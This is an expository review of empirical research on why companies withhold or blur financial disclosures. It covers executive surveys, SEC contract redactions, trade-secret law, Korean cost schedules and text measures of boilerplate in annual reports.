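People in these experiments hid bad news even though they had no competitors or legal advice, so withholding does not require a proprietary cost. Naive readers are enough to make it profitable. This does not show that firms are insincere when they cite competitors, because the experiments did not include competitors. A better test would add a third player who profits from learning the number. If senders then hid high numbers as well as low ones, that would suggest they were protecting secrets.

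Surveys at least reach the people who make these decisions in real firms. The best-known one is by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications*. According to Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, they surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. One question asked what firms gain by limiting the financial information they volunteer. About 300 executives at listed American companies answered as follows:

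| Limiting voluntary disclosure helps to avoid | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a precedent that may be hard to continue | 69.6% | 14.7% |
| Giving away "company secrets" or otherwise harming the firm's competitive position | 58.8% | 24.8% |
| Lawsuits if results fall short of forecasts | 46.4% | 25.5% |
| Follow-up questions about unimportant items | 36.7% | 30.5% |
| Unwanted scrutiny by regulators | 20.3% | 56.7% |
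| Unwanted scrutiny by shareholders and bondholders | 16.8% | 54.8% |

Competitive harm was the second most common reason for withholding information, well ahead of any reason resembling the agency explanation. The most common, fear of setting a precedent, has little to do with competitors. One finance chief compared voluntary disclosure to a treadmill that a company cannot get off, because once a figure has appeared, the market expects it every quarter, whether the news is good or bad. This is a fear of unravelling in practice, since investors would be suspicious if the company stopped reporting the figure.

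Some of the answers on company secrets look sincere. Small firms cited secrecy more often than large ones (64% against 53%), which makes sense if a small firm has fewer products and a rival can learn more from its totals. Unprofitable firms cited it only slightly more often than profitable ones (61% against 58%), which suggests that managers weren't using it as an excuse for poor results. But investors could already see those losses, so unprofitable firms may have had less left to hide. The interviews give more reason for doubt, because finance chiefs did not want to hand sensitive information to competitors "on a platter" even where competitors could work out part of it from trade journals and conferences. Disclosing that part would have done less harm than the finance chiefs implied.

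The low figures for scrutiny are hard to take at face value because, as Graham and colleagues observe, managers may be reluctant to admit this motive. They conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the agency explanation, since executives stressed their careers and reputations elsewhere in the survey. The same executives were quite frank about other things, and 78% said they would sacrifice some of the company's value to report smoother earnings, but they probably did not feel that they were confessing to anything. The finance chiefs in the interviews regarded smooth earnings as obviously desirable, whereas few people would regard hiding from shareholders that way.

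About half of the executives claimed to treat good and bad news alike, 27% said they released bad news faster, and 21% said they released good news faster. Sales had been shrinking by 0.9% at the firms that released good news faster and growing by 9.4% at the firms that released bad news faster. Struggling firms therefore seem more inclined to delay bad news, as the agency explanation predicts. But delay is not the same as omission, and two-thirds of those who answered a follow-up question said that bad news takes longer to analyse.

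Fear of lawsuits can discourage disclosure or speed it up. Nearly half of the executives saw it as a reason to say less about the future, yet more than three-quarters of those who answered a separate question agreed that releasing bad news quickly reduces the risk of a suit. Lu, Shin and Zhang (2019), in *Financial Reporting and Disclosure Practices in China*, put the American questions to board secretaries, the officials responsible for disclosure at Chinese listed companies. These respondents did not regard litigation as a significant constraint, and their firms had no incentive to release bad news faster. Lu and colleagues note that the risk of litigation is much lower in China. On this point, at least, executives' answers seem to reflect the conditions they work under, which supports the view that legal caution is a real motive rather than a polite excuse.

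All these answers concern information that firms were free to withhold. The 59% who cited company secrets therefore had no legal advantage to gain from that answer, unlike a firm that claims an exemption from a reporting duty.

Surveys of firms already required to disclose are scarcer. Chicago Booth's *When Companies Start to Disclose, It's Hard to Stop* describes one of privately held European companies that must publish their accounts. The companies disliked mandatory audits, mainly because of the cost, but felt differently about having to publish. Firms that have published for years may have learned that the harm is small, or may value seeing their rivals' accounts in return. They may also have learned to publish accounts that reveal little, but checking this would require examining the accounts themselves.

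## Evidence from company filings: who withholds, and what disclosure costs

Company filings let researchers compare what executives say about secrecy with what their firms do. American contract filings are especially useful because their omissions are visible. A company listed in the United States must file its material contracts, roughly those that matter to investors, and may redact parts of them. Researchers can rarely read the missing text, but they can count the redactions and track the company's profits, share price and insiders afterwards.

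### Redacting a contract

Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact information from a contract needed permission from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It had to show that the information fell under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, and explain why investors could do without it. According to the law firm Cravath, these applications often required substantial legal analysis, which could be slow and expensive.

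The SEC's *New Rules and Procedures for Exhibits Containing Immaterial, Competitively Harmful Information* (2019) let companies redact exhibits without applying for approval first, starting in April of that year. A company could now leave out information it judged immaterial and competitively harmful to publish, as long as it marked the omissions. SEC staff, who used to review every redaction in advance, now review only those they ask about, and may still request the full text. Skadden's *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information in Agreements* (2023) tells companies to expect questions about whether the missing passages are material.

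Two months later, the Supreme Court changed what counts as confidential under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much individual shops received in food stamps. Lower courts had long required proof that releasing such information would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but the Court rejected that requirement. Information now qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The American Bar Association's *Trade Secret Case Law Report 2018* (2019) describes the decision as a ruling for businesses that want to keep such information confidential.

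The SEC then changed its own test to match. As Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains, a company may now redact information that is not material and is of a type it treats as private or confidential. It no longer has to argue that disclosure would harm it competitively. Trade-secret law requires that information be valuable because it is secret, but the new test depends on how the company treats that type of information, which can include information that is only embarrassing. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) discusses information requests after *Argus Leader* alongside cases in which employers treat workforce diversity figures as secrets. The main remaining limit is that the redacted information must not be material, and the company makes that judgment first.

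Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, call the original two conditions inherently contradictory, because information that would help a rival is likely to interest an investor as well. That is slightly too strong, since the price per tonne in one of the steelmaker's smaller contracts could help its next customer bargain without moving the share price. But the redactions the researchers looked at before starting the study often concerned performance. SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), an account of the research, mentions a supply agreement for aloe vera gel that specified prices and quantities, from which anyone could calculate the revenue.

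### Which companies redact

Redaction makes a company's shares harder to trade. A dealer who quotes prices for buying and selling a share risks trading with someone better informed, and protects himself by widening the gap between the two prices. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that when companies redact, the part of the gap that reflects this risk grows and fewer shares change hands. Companies seem to take this into account, since they redact less when they issue long-term debt and need lenders to trust them.

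Verrecchia and Weber also found more redaction in competitive industries and at loss-making companies. The proprietary-cost explanation fits the link with competition, but the link with losses is harder to interpret because the basic disclosure models do not predict that firms will withhold more when investors already know they are weak.

Companies selling shares to the public for the first time have a particularly strong reason to be open, because investors know so little about them, but many still redact information. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) describes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 American companies that listed between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted at least one material agreement, removing details such as prices, specifications, deadlines and milestone payments. The companies that redacted tended to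 be younger than the rest, spend more on research, have venture-capital backing and work in more competitive industries.

Companies that redacted also sold their new shares at a larger discount. New shares usually rise on their first day of trading, which means the company could have sold them for more. The average rise in the sample was about 21%, and redaction added an estimated seven percentage points. A company that sold $100 million of shares therefore gave up roughly $7 million more if it redacted. Redacting companies' share prices also moved more for company-specific reasons, and this extra volatility took more than three years to disappear.

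Most of these companies were probably not hiding bad news. In the three years after listing, they were more profitable than others in their industries and their sales grew faster. Their insiders also sold shares more slowly than insiders at other companies. People who knew of hidden trouble would have wanted to sell early. Many of the companies raised more money later, once investors had seen some results. Boone takes the good performance as evidence that secrecy helped. It may have, but companies with secrets worth protecting would probably have done well anyway.

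Established companies' redactions look more like attempts to hide bad news. Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su summarise their study in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). To estimate when managers had bad news that was not yet public, they used the bets of short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. They removed the part of these bets that other factors explained, and confirmed that the remainder predicted falling share prices and misstated accounts. When this remainder was high, companies filed more redaction requests in the following quarter, even after the researchers allowed for competition.

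Requests filed when short sellers were unusually pessimistic tended to precede poor profits and share returns, while those filed at other times tended to precede good ones. Bao, Kim and Su conclude that some redactions protect secrets and others conceal bad news. The link with short sellers' pessimism was stronger where chief executives had more of their wealth in company shares and where institutional investors watched less closely, as the agency explanation predicts. It was also stronger where the risk of lawsuits was low, so legal caution is unlikely to explain it.

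The study's opening example is Tesla, which lost $955 million over two quarters of 2017 and made almost 3,000 redactions. But Tesla was also starting production of a new car, the Model 3, and had supplier terms to protect. The same doubt applies to the whole study, because a company whose rivals are catching up attracts short sellers and also has more reason to hide its contracts. The usual measures of competition may not capture that threat.

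### After companies began to judge for themselves

After the 2019 change let companies redact without prior approval, redactions became 23% more frequent, according to SMU Cox. Companies that were highly profitable, spent heavily on research or filed many contracts were the most likely to start redacting. They may already have had secrets that weren't worth the cost of an application. If so, the old procedure had been exposing honest firms to competitors. On this evidence alone, the change looks fairly harmless.

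For contracts filed between 2007 and April 2019, Thompson and colleagues found that share prices took longer to absorb information after a redacted filing than after a complete one, and that insiders traded more. The insider trading suggests that some of the missing passages mattered more to investors than the rule allowed. After the April 2019 change, the increase in insider trading grew, but share prices did not take any longer to absorb information than before.

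Insiders both bought and sold shares. Bao, Gong and Su (2025), who studied filings from July 2008 to December 2018 in *To benefit or Signal?*, think the purchases were probably meant to reassure investors, and do not take them as a sign that companies were hiding good news as often as bad. Insiders tended to buy only when the redacted filing had unsettled the market, and on average they made no profit. Their sales were larger and continued for longer, and Bao and colleagues conclude that insiders do trade on what the company has redacted.

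This shows that companies applied the materiality condition loosely, or at least more narrowly than an investor would. It doesn't prove that their claims of competitive harm were false, because the same passage can be valuable to both a rival and an investor. The finding that more profitable firms started redacting doesn't justify how companies applied the condition, since a profitable company can still have a contract whose terms would disappoint its shareholders.

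### Changing the value of a secret

A better test of the competitive motive would use a change that makes secrets more valuable at some firms and affects nothing else. Most older studies instead compared industries and measured competition by market concentration, the share of sales that goes to the largest firms. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) explain in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* why these comparisons have not settled the question.

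For one thing, a concentrated market may have little rivalry between existing firms but attract newcomers, and disclosure theory makes opposite predictions depending on which matters more. Many researchers also measured concentration from a database that covered only listed companies, and many of the published results reversed when others added private firms. Finally, the number of firms in an industry affects investors as well as competitors. Shareholders in one of fifty similar steelmakers can learn a lot from what the other forty-nine disclose, so their own company gains less by publishing and might disclose little even if it had no secrets.

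Li, Lin and Zhang used court rulings instead. Since the 1970s, courts in some American states have accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets an employer stop someone from joining another company where they would unavoidably use the employer's secrets. A rival that can no longer hire the steelmaker's sales manager has to learn about the steelmaker some other way, perhaps from its filings. The doctrine should therefore make published information more valuable to rivals and more costly to the firm that publishes it.

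State courts accepted the doctrine in different years, so the researchers could compare companies in states that had just adopted it with companies elsewhere over the same period. A national recession or a new accounting standard would affect both groups, so it could not explain a change in only one. But the comparison is valid only if disclosure in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, and if the court's decision affected disclosure only by making secrets more valuable.

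They studied whether companies disclose the names of their major customers. American accounting rules require a company to report any customer that provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to name it. During the period of the study, a separate securities rule did require the name if losing the customer would seriously damage the company. Companies largely judged for themselves whether a loss would be that serious, and many wrote "Customer A" instead of a name. A company knows who its major customers are, so the doubt in Dye's model about what managers know does not arise here. Naming a customer also carries a risk, because a rival could approach that customer directly.

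After a state adopted the doctrine, its companies revealed less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger where new competitors posed a greater threat, where the industry was more volatile, and where companies depended less on outside finance. All three differences are consistent with companies weighing competitive harm against the benefit of pleasing investors. The sample contained more than 28,000 annual observations of companies between 1994 and 2010, according to Tan's article for Singapore Management University.

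Another study of the doctrine, *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity* (2021), also found that companies in the affected states included less proprietary information in their annual reports. Their share prices moved more closely with the rest of the market, as they would if investors knew less about each company.

This is the best evidence so far that competition by itself makes firms withhold information. It has some weak points:

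- **The doctrine may change more than disclosure costs.** *Trade Secrets* (2018) found that it also made individual inventors less innovative, partly because their employers relied more on secrecy and less on patents. A company that invents less might have different customers, or less to tell investors about them. The doctrine also makes it harder for managers to leave, and a manager with nowhere to go has more reason to hide poor results.
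- **It may lower disclosure costs.** *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* argues that forecasts become safer to publish under the doctrine. A rival may learn that demand will rise but lack the know-how to respond.
- **Customer names do not interest only competitors.** *To tell or not to tell?* (2023) found that Chinese companies named fewer customers when a reform exposed them to short sellers, after its authors had controlled for proprietary costs. The effect was larger at companies whose reported revenue depended more on managers' discretion.

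The first two readings of the doctrine's effect on disclosure costs can both be right, for different kinds of information. A rival could learn a customer's name from either a former employee or a filing, so blocking one source makes the other more valuable. A forecast may be useful to the rival only when combined with what the employee knows, so blocking the employee makes the forecast less dangerous to disclose. Either a rise or a fall in disclosure after the doctrine is adopted could therefore count as support for the proprietary-cost explanation, so researchers need to say in advance which kind of information they are studying and why.

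The Chinese result poses a bigger problem for the customer-name study. A short seller who knows the steelmaker's largest customer can visit that customer's factory and check whether it really buys as much steel as the steelmaker reports. A manager who has inflated sales would therefore rather keep the name out of the accounts, and could cite competition as the reason.

Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, used a different legal change, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that American states adopted in different years. Glaeser also measured companies' reliance on trade secrets, using statements in their annual reports and later lawsuits. Companies that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information but volunteered more information of other kinds. Overall, they became less transparent.

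The added disclosures are hard to reconcile with a simple agency explanation, since a manager trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to volunteer more information to shareholders. They fit a company that wants to keep investors informed without helping its competitors. They also show how a longer report can contain less of what matters. However, Glaeser's legal change has a weakness similar to the doctrine's. *Secrecy and Patents* found 38.6% fewer patents a year after states adopted the Act. Patents are public, so companies seem to have changed how they protected their technology, and perhaps what technology they developed, as well as what they wrote in their reports.

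### What a published cost breakdown costs

These studies show that firms act as if disclosure would harm them, but the firms might be overestimating the harm, as some of the American finance chiefs seemed to. Researchers have to look at profits to measure the actual harm.

Until 2003, South Korea required listed manufacturers to publish a detailed schedule of their production costs, divided into raw materials, labour and overheads. Hyundai's schedule revealed far more about how it made cars than General Motors' annual report did. In 2004, the regulator made the schedule voluntary, along with ten others. Shareholders were about to gain wider rights to sue over false accounts, and the regulator argued that requiring companies to publish proprietary information would then be too great a legal burden.

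Berger, Choi and Tomar (2019), in *Breaking it Down*, asked which companies stopped publishing. They expected it to be those with unusual cost structures, which may reflect a cheaper way of making things. To measure how unusual a company was, they took the share of its costs in each of the three categories, subtracted the industry average, squared the differences and added them up, so a company that matches the average scores zero. If the industry spends 60% on materials, 20% on labour and 20% on overheads, and the steelmaker spends 70%, 10% and 20%, its score is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.02.

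Companies with unusual costs were more likely to withhold the schedule. A typical difference in the cost measure (one standard deviation) raised the probability by about 6.3 percentage points, and a typical difference in market share raised it by 4.7. Private companies that had been publishing the schedule voluntarily showed a similar pattern, though it weakened in comparisons within the same industry. Neither pressure from stock-market investors nor fear of the new class actions explains their behaviour, because private companies faced neither. Listed companies also had little to fear from the lawsuits, as shareholders brought only five between 2005 and 2012.

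The researchers then paired each company that stopped publishing with a similar one in its industry that continued. Over the following years, gross profit (sales minus the cost of producing the goods) rose 6.3% at the companies that stopped, relative to the others. Their shares also became 8.5% less liquid, meaning harder to trade without moving the price. In the final version of the study, Berger and colleagues put the gain in profitability at 1.6 percentage points, which is large for manufacturers whose gross profit averaged about 20%.

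Berger and colleagues argue that this rules out the agency explanation, because profits would have fallen if managers had used the secrecy to hide waste. Falling profits would have supported that explanation, but their absence doesn't rule it out, since a manager may also hide old mistakes while the business improves. The schedule also covered factories more than the conduct of top management, so it was not very likely to reveal agency problems. The result is good evidence about cost breakdowns but weaker evidence about matters such as lawsuits or safety failures.

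Timing is also a problem, because companies chose whether to withhold, and one that expected its new production method to raise profits had good reason to stop publishing just before they rose. If companies timed their withholding this way, competition would still be the motive, but the 6.3% would overstate how much publication had cost them. The researchers acknowledge that pairing similar companies cannot remove this problem.

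The share of listed companies that withheld the schedule kept growing and approached 80% by 2013. Berger and colleagues suggest that some companies were reluctant at first to stop providing what investors had come to expect. If so, a company's disclosures for some years after a rule ends may reflect the old rule more than the value of the company's secrets.

### A company's loss and society's loss

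Suppose a rival learns from the steelmaker's cost schedule that it is overpaying for ore. The rival finds a cheaper supplier, lowers its prices and wins customers. The steelmaker loses €5 million in profit, and can truthfully call the loss competitive harm. But the rival now makes steel more cheaply and some customers pay less, so society may be better off.

Korean managers told Berger and colleagues that they used competitors' schedules in this way. A company that learned its materials were relatively expensive might look for new suppliers, and one with high labour costs might try to raise productivity. The study's main estimate does not show how much of the gain from withholding came at other firms' expense. It compares firms that withheld the schedule with firms that kept publishing it, and the publishers may have done worse because they could no longer learn from the others. Profitability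 also became more unequal in industries where more companies withheld the schedule, which suggests weaker firms were slower to catch up.

In *An Argument for Imposing Disclosure Requirements on Public Companies*, the legal scholar Guttentag (2004) uses this difference to argue for stricter rules. A company bears the cost of disclosing but does not capture all the benefits to other firms, so it will disclose too little if left to itself. Guttentag concludes that American companies should have to publish substantially more of the information their managers use to run the business. On this view, what competitors would learn, which companies cite as a reason not to disclose, is partly a benefit.

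Guttentag also recognises that the argument has a limit. If rivals can copy every saving, the steelmaker may not bother to look for the next one. Patent law deals with this problem by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publication, but a reporting rule requires publication without granting a monopoly. Society's loss from disclosure is therefore mostly the innovation that companies abandon because of it, which is much harder to observe than a fall in one company's profit.

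Shale gas drillers crack rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals, and they regard the mixture as valuable know-how. In *Learning by Viewing?*, Fetter, Steck, Timmins and colleagues (2018) studied Pennsylvania, a rare case where they could see which chemicals companies had used even before disclosure made the mixtures public. They also knew when information about each well became available to competitors, so they could compare what companies did before and after seeing each other's choices.

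After disclosure, the companies' mixtures became more alike, in a pattern that suggested copying. Companies that chose carefully whom to copy drilled more productive wells, while the pioneers experimented less. The industry's complaint was therefore at least partly sincere, though disclosure also did some good. Whether disclosure does more good than harm depends on how much the lost experiments would have been worth, and the answer could well change over time, because copying improves wells at once while the losses from missed discoveries come later.

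For financial accounts, the evidence on innovation is less favourable to disclosure. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) found that forcing companies to publish their accounts discouraged innovation in two settings. The first was a set of European rules that require private companies to publish once they pass a certain size. The thresholds differ between countries, so similar industries face different amounts of compulsory reporting. The second was a German reform that began to enforce a publication duty many private companies had ignored.

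They also found that competitors, suppliers and customers appeared to learn from the accounts, but not enough to offset the decline in the number of companies that innovated. Innovation became concentrated in a few large firms. This is a more serious objection to disclosure than one company's lost profit because it concerns whole industries. In principle, though, a few large innovators could produce as much value as many small ones. Ordinary accounts contain no recipes or designs, so if they discourage innovation, they probably do so by showing others which businesses are profitable enough to imitate or press for better terms.

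Berger and colleagues found much the same in an experiment they added to the later version of the Korean study. In it, 1,257 managers of listed American companies said they would invest less in better production methods if they had to publish a cost breakdown. The American accounting board was considering such a requirement at the time, so the managers had an interest in making it sound harmful. The European result is more convincing because it concerns what companies did.

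Customers can also lose when disclosure benefits every company in an industry. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas found that when illegal price-fixing became riskier, American companies began to publish more detail about their customers, contracts and products, the kinds of information that others redact as commercially sensitive. Competitors could use these details to avoid undercutting each other without making an illegal agreement. The companies also became vaguer about their competitive environment, which an antitrust authority might have wanted to know about.

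## Text analysis of generic wording

Researchers have to measure how vague the text is because they cannot count generic wording as they count redactions. They usually use software for this because American annual reports run to tens of thousands of words.

### Scoring a sentence

The simplest measure counts names and numbers. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) used a program to count mentions of people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. They divided this count by the number of words and called the result specificity.

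Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, also looked for shared and repeated wording in the 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained any four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year, and as "sticky" if it repeated any eight-word phrase from the company's previous report.

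Suppose the steelmaker with the cracked plate is choosing between the first two statements in this table:

| Statement | Words | Names and numbers | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are party to legal proceedings, and an adverse outcome could materially affect our results. | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A Rotterdam shipyard is suing us over cracked plate. We set aside €47 million and expect judgment in March 2027. | 20 | 3 | 0.15 |
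| In 2026, as in 2025, we sold steel in France, Germany and Italy, and legal proceedings could affect our results. | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Our largest customer has stopped paying us. | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The Rotterdam statement scores 3/20, or 0.15, because it names a place, a sum and a date. The generic statement scores zero. If three-quarters of companies used the phrase "could materially affect our" that year, all 15 words of the generic statement would also count as boilerplate.

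The other two statements show how easily the count can mislead. The list of countries scores highest but contains no information about the lawsuit, while the news about the customer scores zero. Stickiness has a similar flaw. If the judgment slipped by a year and the steelmaker changed only the date, the whole Rotterdam statement would count as repetition, even though the delay is what investors would want to know.

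Hope and colleagues compared their program's scores with ratings by accounting students, who rated 94 companies' risk descriptions from 1 (not specific at all) to 5. The correlation was 0.51, so the program's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the students' ratings. The program is good enough for comparing thousands of companies, but its scores would be a poor basis for accusing a single company of evasion.

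### Specific risks and share prices

Since 2005, the SEC has required annual reports to include a section on risks. Hope and colleagues analyzed 14,865 of these sections from 2006 to 2011 and found about five names or numbers per 100 words, fewer than in the rest of the report.

One high-scoring company, a maker of truck and bus parts in Portland, Oregon, disclosed a product liability case against it, pollution that had spread from its site to neighbouring land, and the sum it had set aside for the clean-up. Tennant, a low-scoring manufacturer, warned that people who misused its products might get hurt and sue. It also said that it bought some components from a single supplier, without naming the supplier or the components. Tennant's low score doesn't show that it was hiding anything, because it may not have had a known pollution problem to describe, as the Portland company did.

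Investors did seem to learn something from specific wording. In the three days around a filing, the average company's share price moved by 4%, up or down, beyond what general market factors explained. A typical difference in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to that movement and about 2% to trading volume. Dates and sums of money mattered most, while the names of people, places and organisations had no significant effect of their own.

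These effects are small, and companies that write specifically might differ from those that write vaguely in other ways that move share prices. To test this, Hope and colleagues checked whether each company's 2006 specificity score predicted its share price movements in 2001–2004, before the risk section existed. It didn't, so a lasting difference between the companies is a less likely explanation.

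Specific risk disclosures may also help analysts judge how uncertain their forecasts are. Morgan Stanley's analysts publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation alongside their main forecast, and a wide gap between the two should mean that the main forecast could be far off. In a sample of 627 cases, the gap was a reliable sign of this only for companies with specific risk sections. The sample is small and comes from one bank.

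Companies that spent more on research, relative to their size, wrote vaguer risk sections. This fits the proprietary-cost explanation, but research spending is only a rough measure of secrets. A drug company's main risk may be that an experimental treatment fails, and it may have few names or sums to give when describing that risk. Adding market concentration and institutional ownership, rough measures of competition and of supervision by shareholders, did not improve the prediction of how specific a section was. Companies with volatile share prices wrote more specific sections. This does not fit the agency explanation well, since their managers presumably had more problems to hide.

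### Why lawyers like long warnings

American courts may give companies a good reason to be vague. A 1995 law protects them from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with "meaningful" warnings. According to the congressional report on the law, boilerplate would not qualify.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined more than 500 court opinions and found that judges were less likely to consider warnings inadequate if they were long and unspecific. Judges' most common reason for rejecting a warning was that it left out an important risk, and a broad warning leaves out less. One court accepted a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had already approved. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of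 published risk descriptions to help clients write their own.

This supports the legal-caution explanation, because even a company with nothing to hide has a reason to copy other companies' wording. But the comparison covers only companies that shareholders sued, and those that gave specific warnings may also have had specific problems that made their forecasts harder to defend. Vague wording can also lead to lawsuits. Hope and colleagues mention one from 2015, in which shareholders accused the retailer Wayfair of discussing competition without naming its rival Overstock.

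The average number of risks disclosed per company kept rising after the SEC tried to shorten risk descriptions in 2020, and reached nearly 32 in 2023, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026). The committee, which corporations help fund, blames lawsuits for the increase and wants more legal protection for companies that cut uninformative warnings.

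### How annual reports grew

Generic wording had been spreading for much longer. Dyer and colleagues analysed 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013, during which the median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amounts of boilerplate and of text repeated from the previous year's report roughly tripled. After allowing for company size, losses, complexity and other factors, the number of specific details, such as names, dates and amounts, fell by about 0.7 per 1,000 words each year. The average over the whole period was 52 per 1,000 words.

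A report's specificity score can fall even as the number of facts in it rises. If a report doubles in length while its specificity falls by a quarter, it contains 50% more names and numbers, but readers have to search through more text to find them.

Dyer and colleagues traced the source of the extra text with a program that groups words into topics by how often they appear together. Of the 150 topics, three accounted for nearly all the growth: the fair value of assets, internal controls over accounting, and risk factors. Each expanded sharply when a new rule took effect. The topics of internal controls and risk factors barely appeared in annual reports from outside the United States, where the American rules on them did not apply.

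Paragraphs on the risk topic contained about 14 names or numbers per 1,000 words, compared with 54 in text unrelated to compliance. The method probably exaggerates this gap. The words that define the risk topic include "future", "ability" and "adversely", so the program may well assign a paragraph about a named customer to another topic.

Dyer and colleagues found some support for each explanation of vagueness. Of the broad subjects, research and intellectual property had the least specific text, which they attribute to proprietary costs. Loss-making companies used about two fewer names or numbers per 1,000 words than profitable ones, which is consistent with managers obscuring poor results.

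The rules also produced generic text. Before risk sections became compulsory, companies with volatile share prices were already writing a good deal about their risks. The largest increase afterwards came from companies with stable share prices, and their text was more generic. They may have had little to report but still had to write something. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any one of these findings because the study is so high-level.

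### New duties to describe

In 2020 the SEC began requiring companies to describe their "human capital", roughly their workforce, where this was material to understanding the business. Many investors had asked for standard figures, such as pay and staff turnover. The SEC refused to require any, saying that companies differ too much, and it declined to define human capital.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Human Capital Disclosure* (2021) covers the first 100 reports from companies worth at least $1 billion, and describes most of the new text as boilerplate with few figures. Some companies left out figures they had already collected, so the cost of collecting the data can't explain the omission. They already had to give the federal government a breakdown of their staff by race, gender and other characteristics, but Law360's *Most Firms Withhold Hard Data In Human Capital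 Disclosures* reports that a review of more than 400 filings found only 16 companies that published it.

Companies did publish more figures over time. For *Human Capital Disclosures*, Bourveau, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) collected workforce figures by hand from 12,356 annual reports. Excluding total headcount and a few other long-established items, the share of companies giving at least one figure rose from 40% before the rule to 72% after it. Most of the increase was in figures on diversity and staff turnover. The pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests had drawn attention to both topics, so the rule may not explain the whole increase.

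Companies still published different figures, which made the companies hard to compare. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board recommends specific workforce figures for each industry, but for 98% of these, fewer than three-quarters of the industry's companies published the figure. Companies did not converge on a common set in the three years after the rule.

Companies with poor safety records were less likely to publish safety figures, but no less likely to publish other workforce figures. A competitor could do little with an accident rate, so the agency explanation seems to fit. Almost everyone interviewed at 16 companies said that companies typically report figures that suit their corporate story and don't make them look bad.

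Other omissions had more ordinary causes. Companies operating in many countries published fewer breakdowns of where and how their staff worked, probably because the data were hard to collect. Companies operating in many American states published fewer diversity figures, perhaps because any figure would have drawn objections from some people.

Text without standard figures can still be informative. Sensoy and White (2025), in *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover*, compared filings with 8.6 million career histories. Companies changed the amount and tone of their writing about turnover as their actual turnover changed. The response was strongest at companies with mostly highly skilled staff, which presumably had the most to lose if rivals hired their employees.

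Secrecy is easier to understand when companies must describe their strategy and business model, as they do in Britain. Rawsthorne (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Disclosure of Value Creation*, found these descriptions less specific than managers' other commentary, less precise about timing and more positive in tone. Companies still adapted the topics to how they made money, so the descriptions were not mere padding. Both proprietary costs and incentives to obscure the truth helped predict which companies wrote this way, so neither explanation is enough alone.

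Britain at first let companies decline to follow the requirement if they explained why, and later made it law. Rawsthorne compared companies on London's main market with those on AIM, its market for smaller companies. The optional version had a modest effect, whereas the law led companies to write considerably more, cover more topics and focus more on the long term.

### Letters from the regulator

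A regulator can also object to vague text after a company publishes it. SEC staff review filings and send companies comment letters. Hope and colleagues quote a letter to Eagle Materials, a building-materials supplier, in which the reviewer called a warning about pension assets "too broad and generic" and questioned why the risk would be unique to the company.

SEC comment letters also influence companies that don't receive them. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, measured specificity by the wording that remained after they removed language common to an industry or to companies generally. After the SEC commented on an industry leader's risk section, companies that had received no letter wrote more specifically the following year. They also revised their text more after letters to a close rival or to many companies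 in their industry.

If a letter to another company was enough to make these companies add detail, disclosing it can't have been very harmful. For them, at least, loose rules and habit seem to have mattered more than protecting trade secrets.

Brown and colleagues also found that greater specificity made a company less likely to receive a letter about its next risk section. By contrast, *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* reports that companies whose wording resembled their industry's received fewer letters. Both findings could be right. Companies that have just seen a competitor's letter may correct the fault it describes, while in ordinary years SEC staff who read a whole industry's filings may notice text that stands out.

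Regulators' letters can also lengthen disclosures without making them more specific. Cong, Li and colleagues, in *SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, found that companies wrote more about climate risks after the SEC's climate letters of 2021 and 2022. But the researchers counted phrases about climate change, and a company can add many of those without disclosing any new facts about itself.

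### What a score cannot detect

Two steelmakers may publish the same sentence about legal proceedings even if one faces a €47 million claim and the other has only a few disputed invoices. The sentence scores zero for specificity in both cases. Statistics can show that vagueness is more common among companies with large research budgets or recent losses, but not what either steelmaker left out, or why. Bourveau and colleagues could learn more about safety figures because they were able to compare company reports with government accident records.

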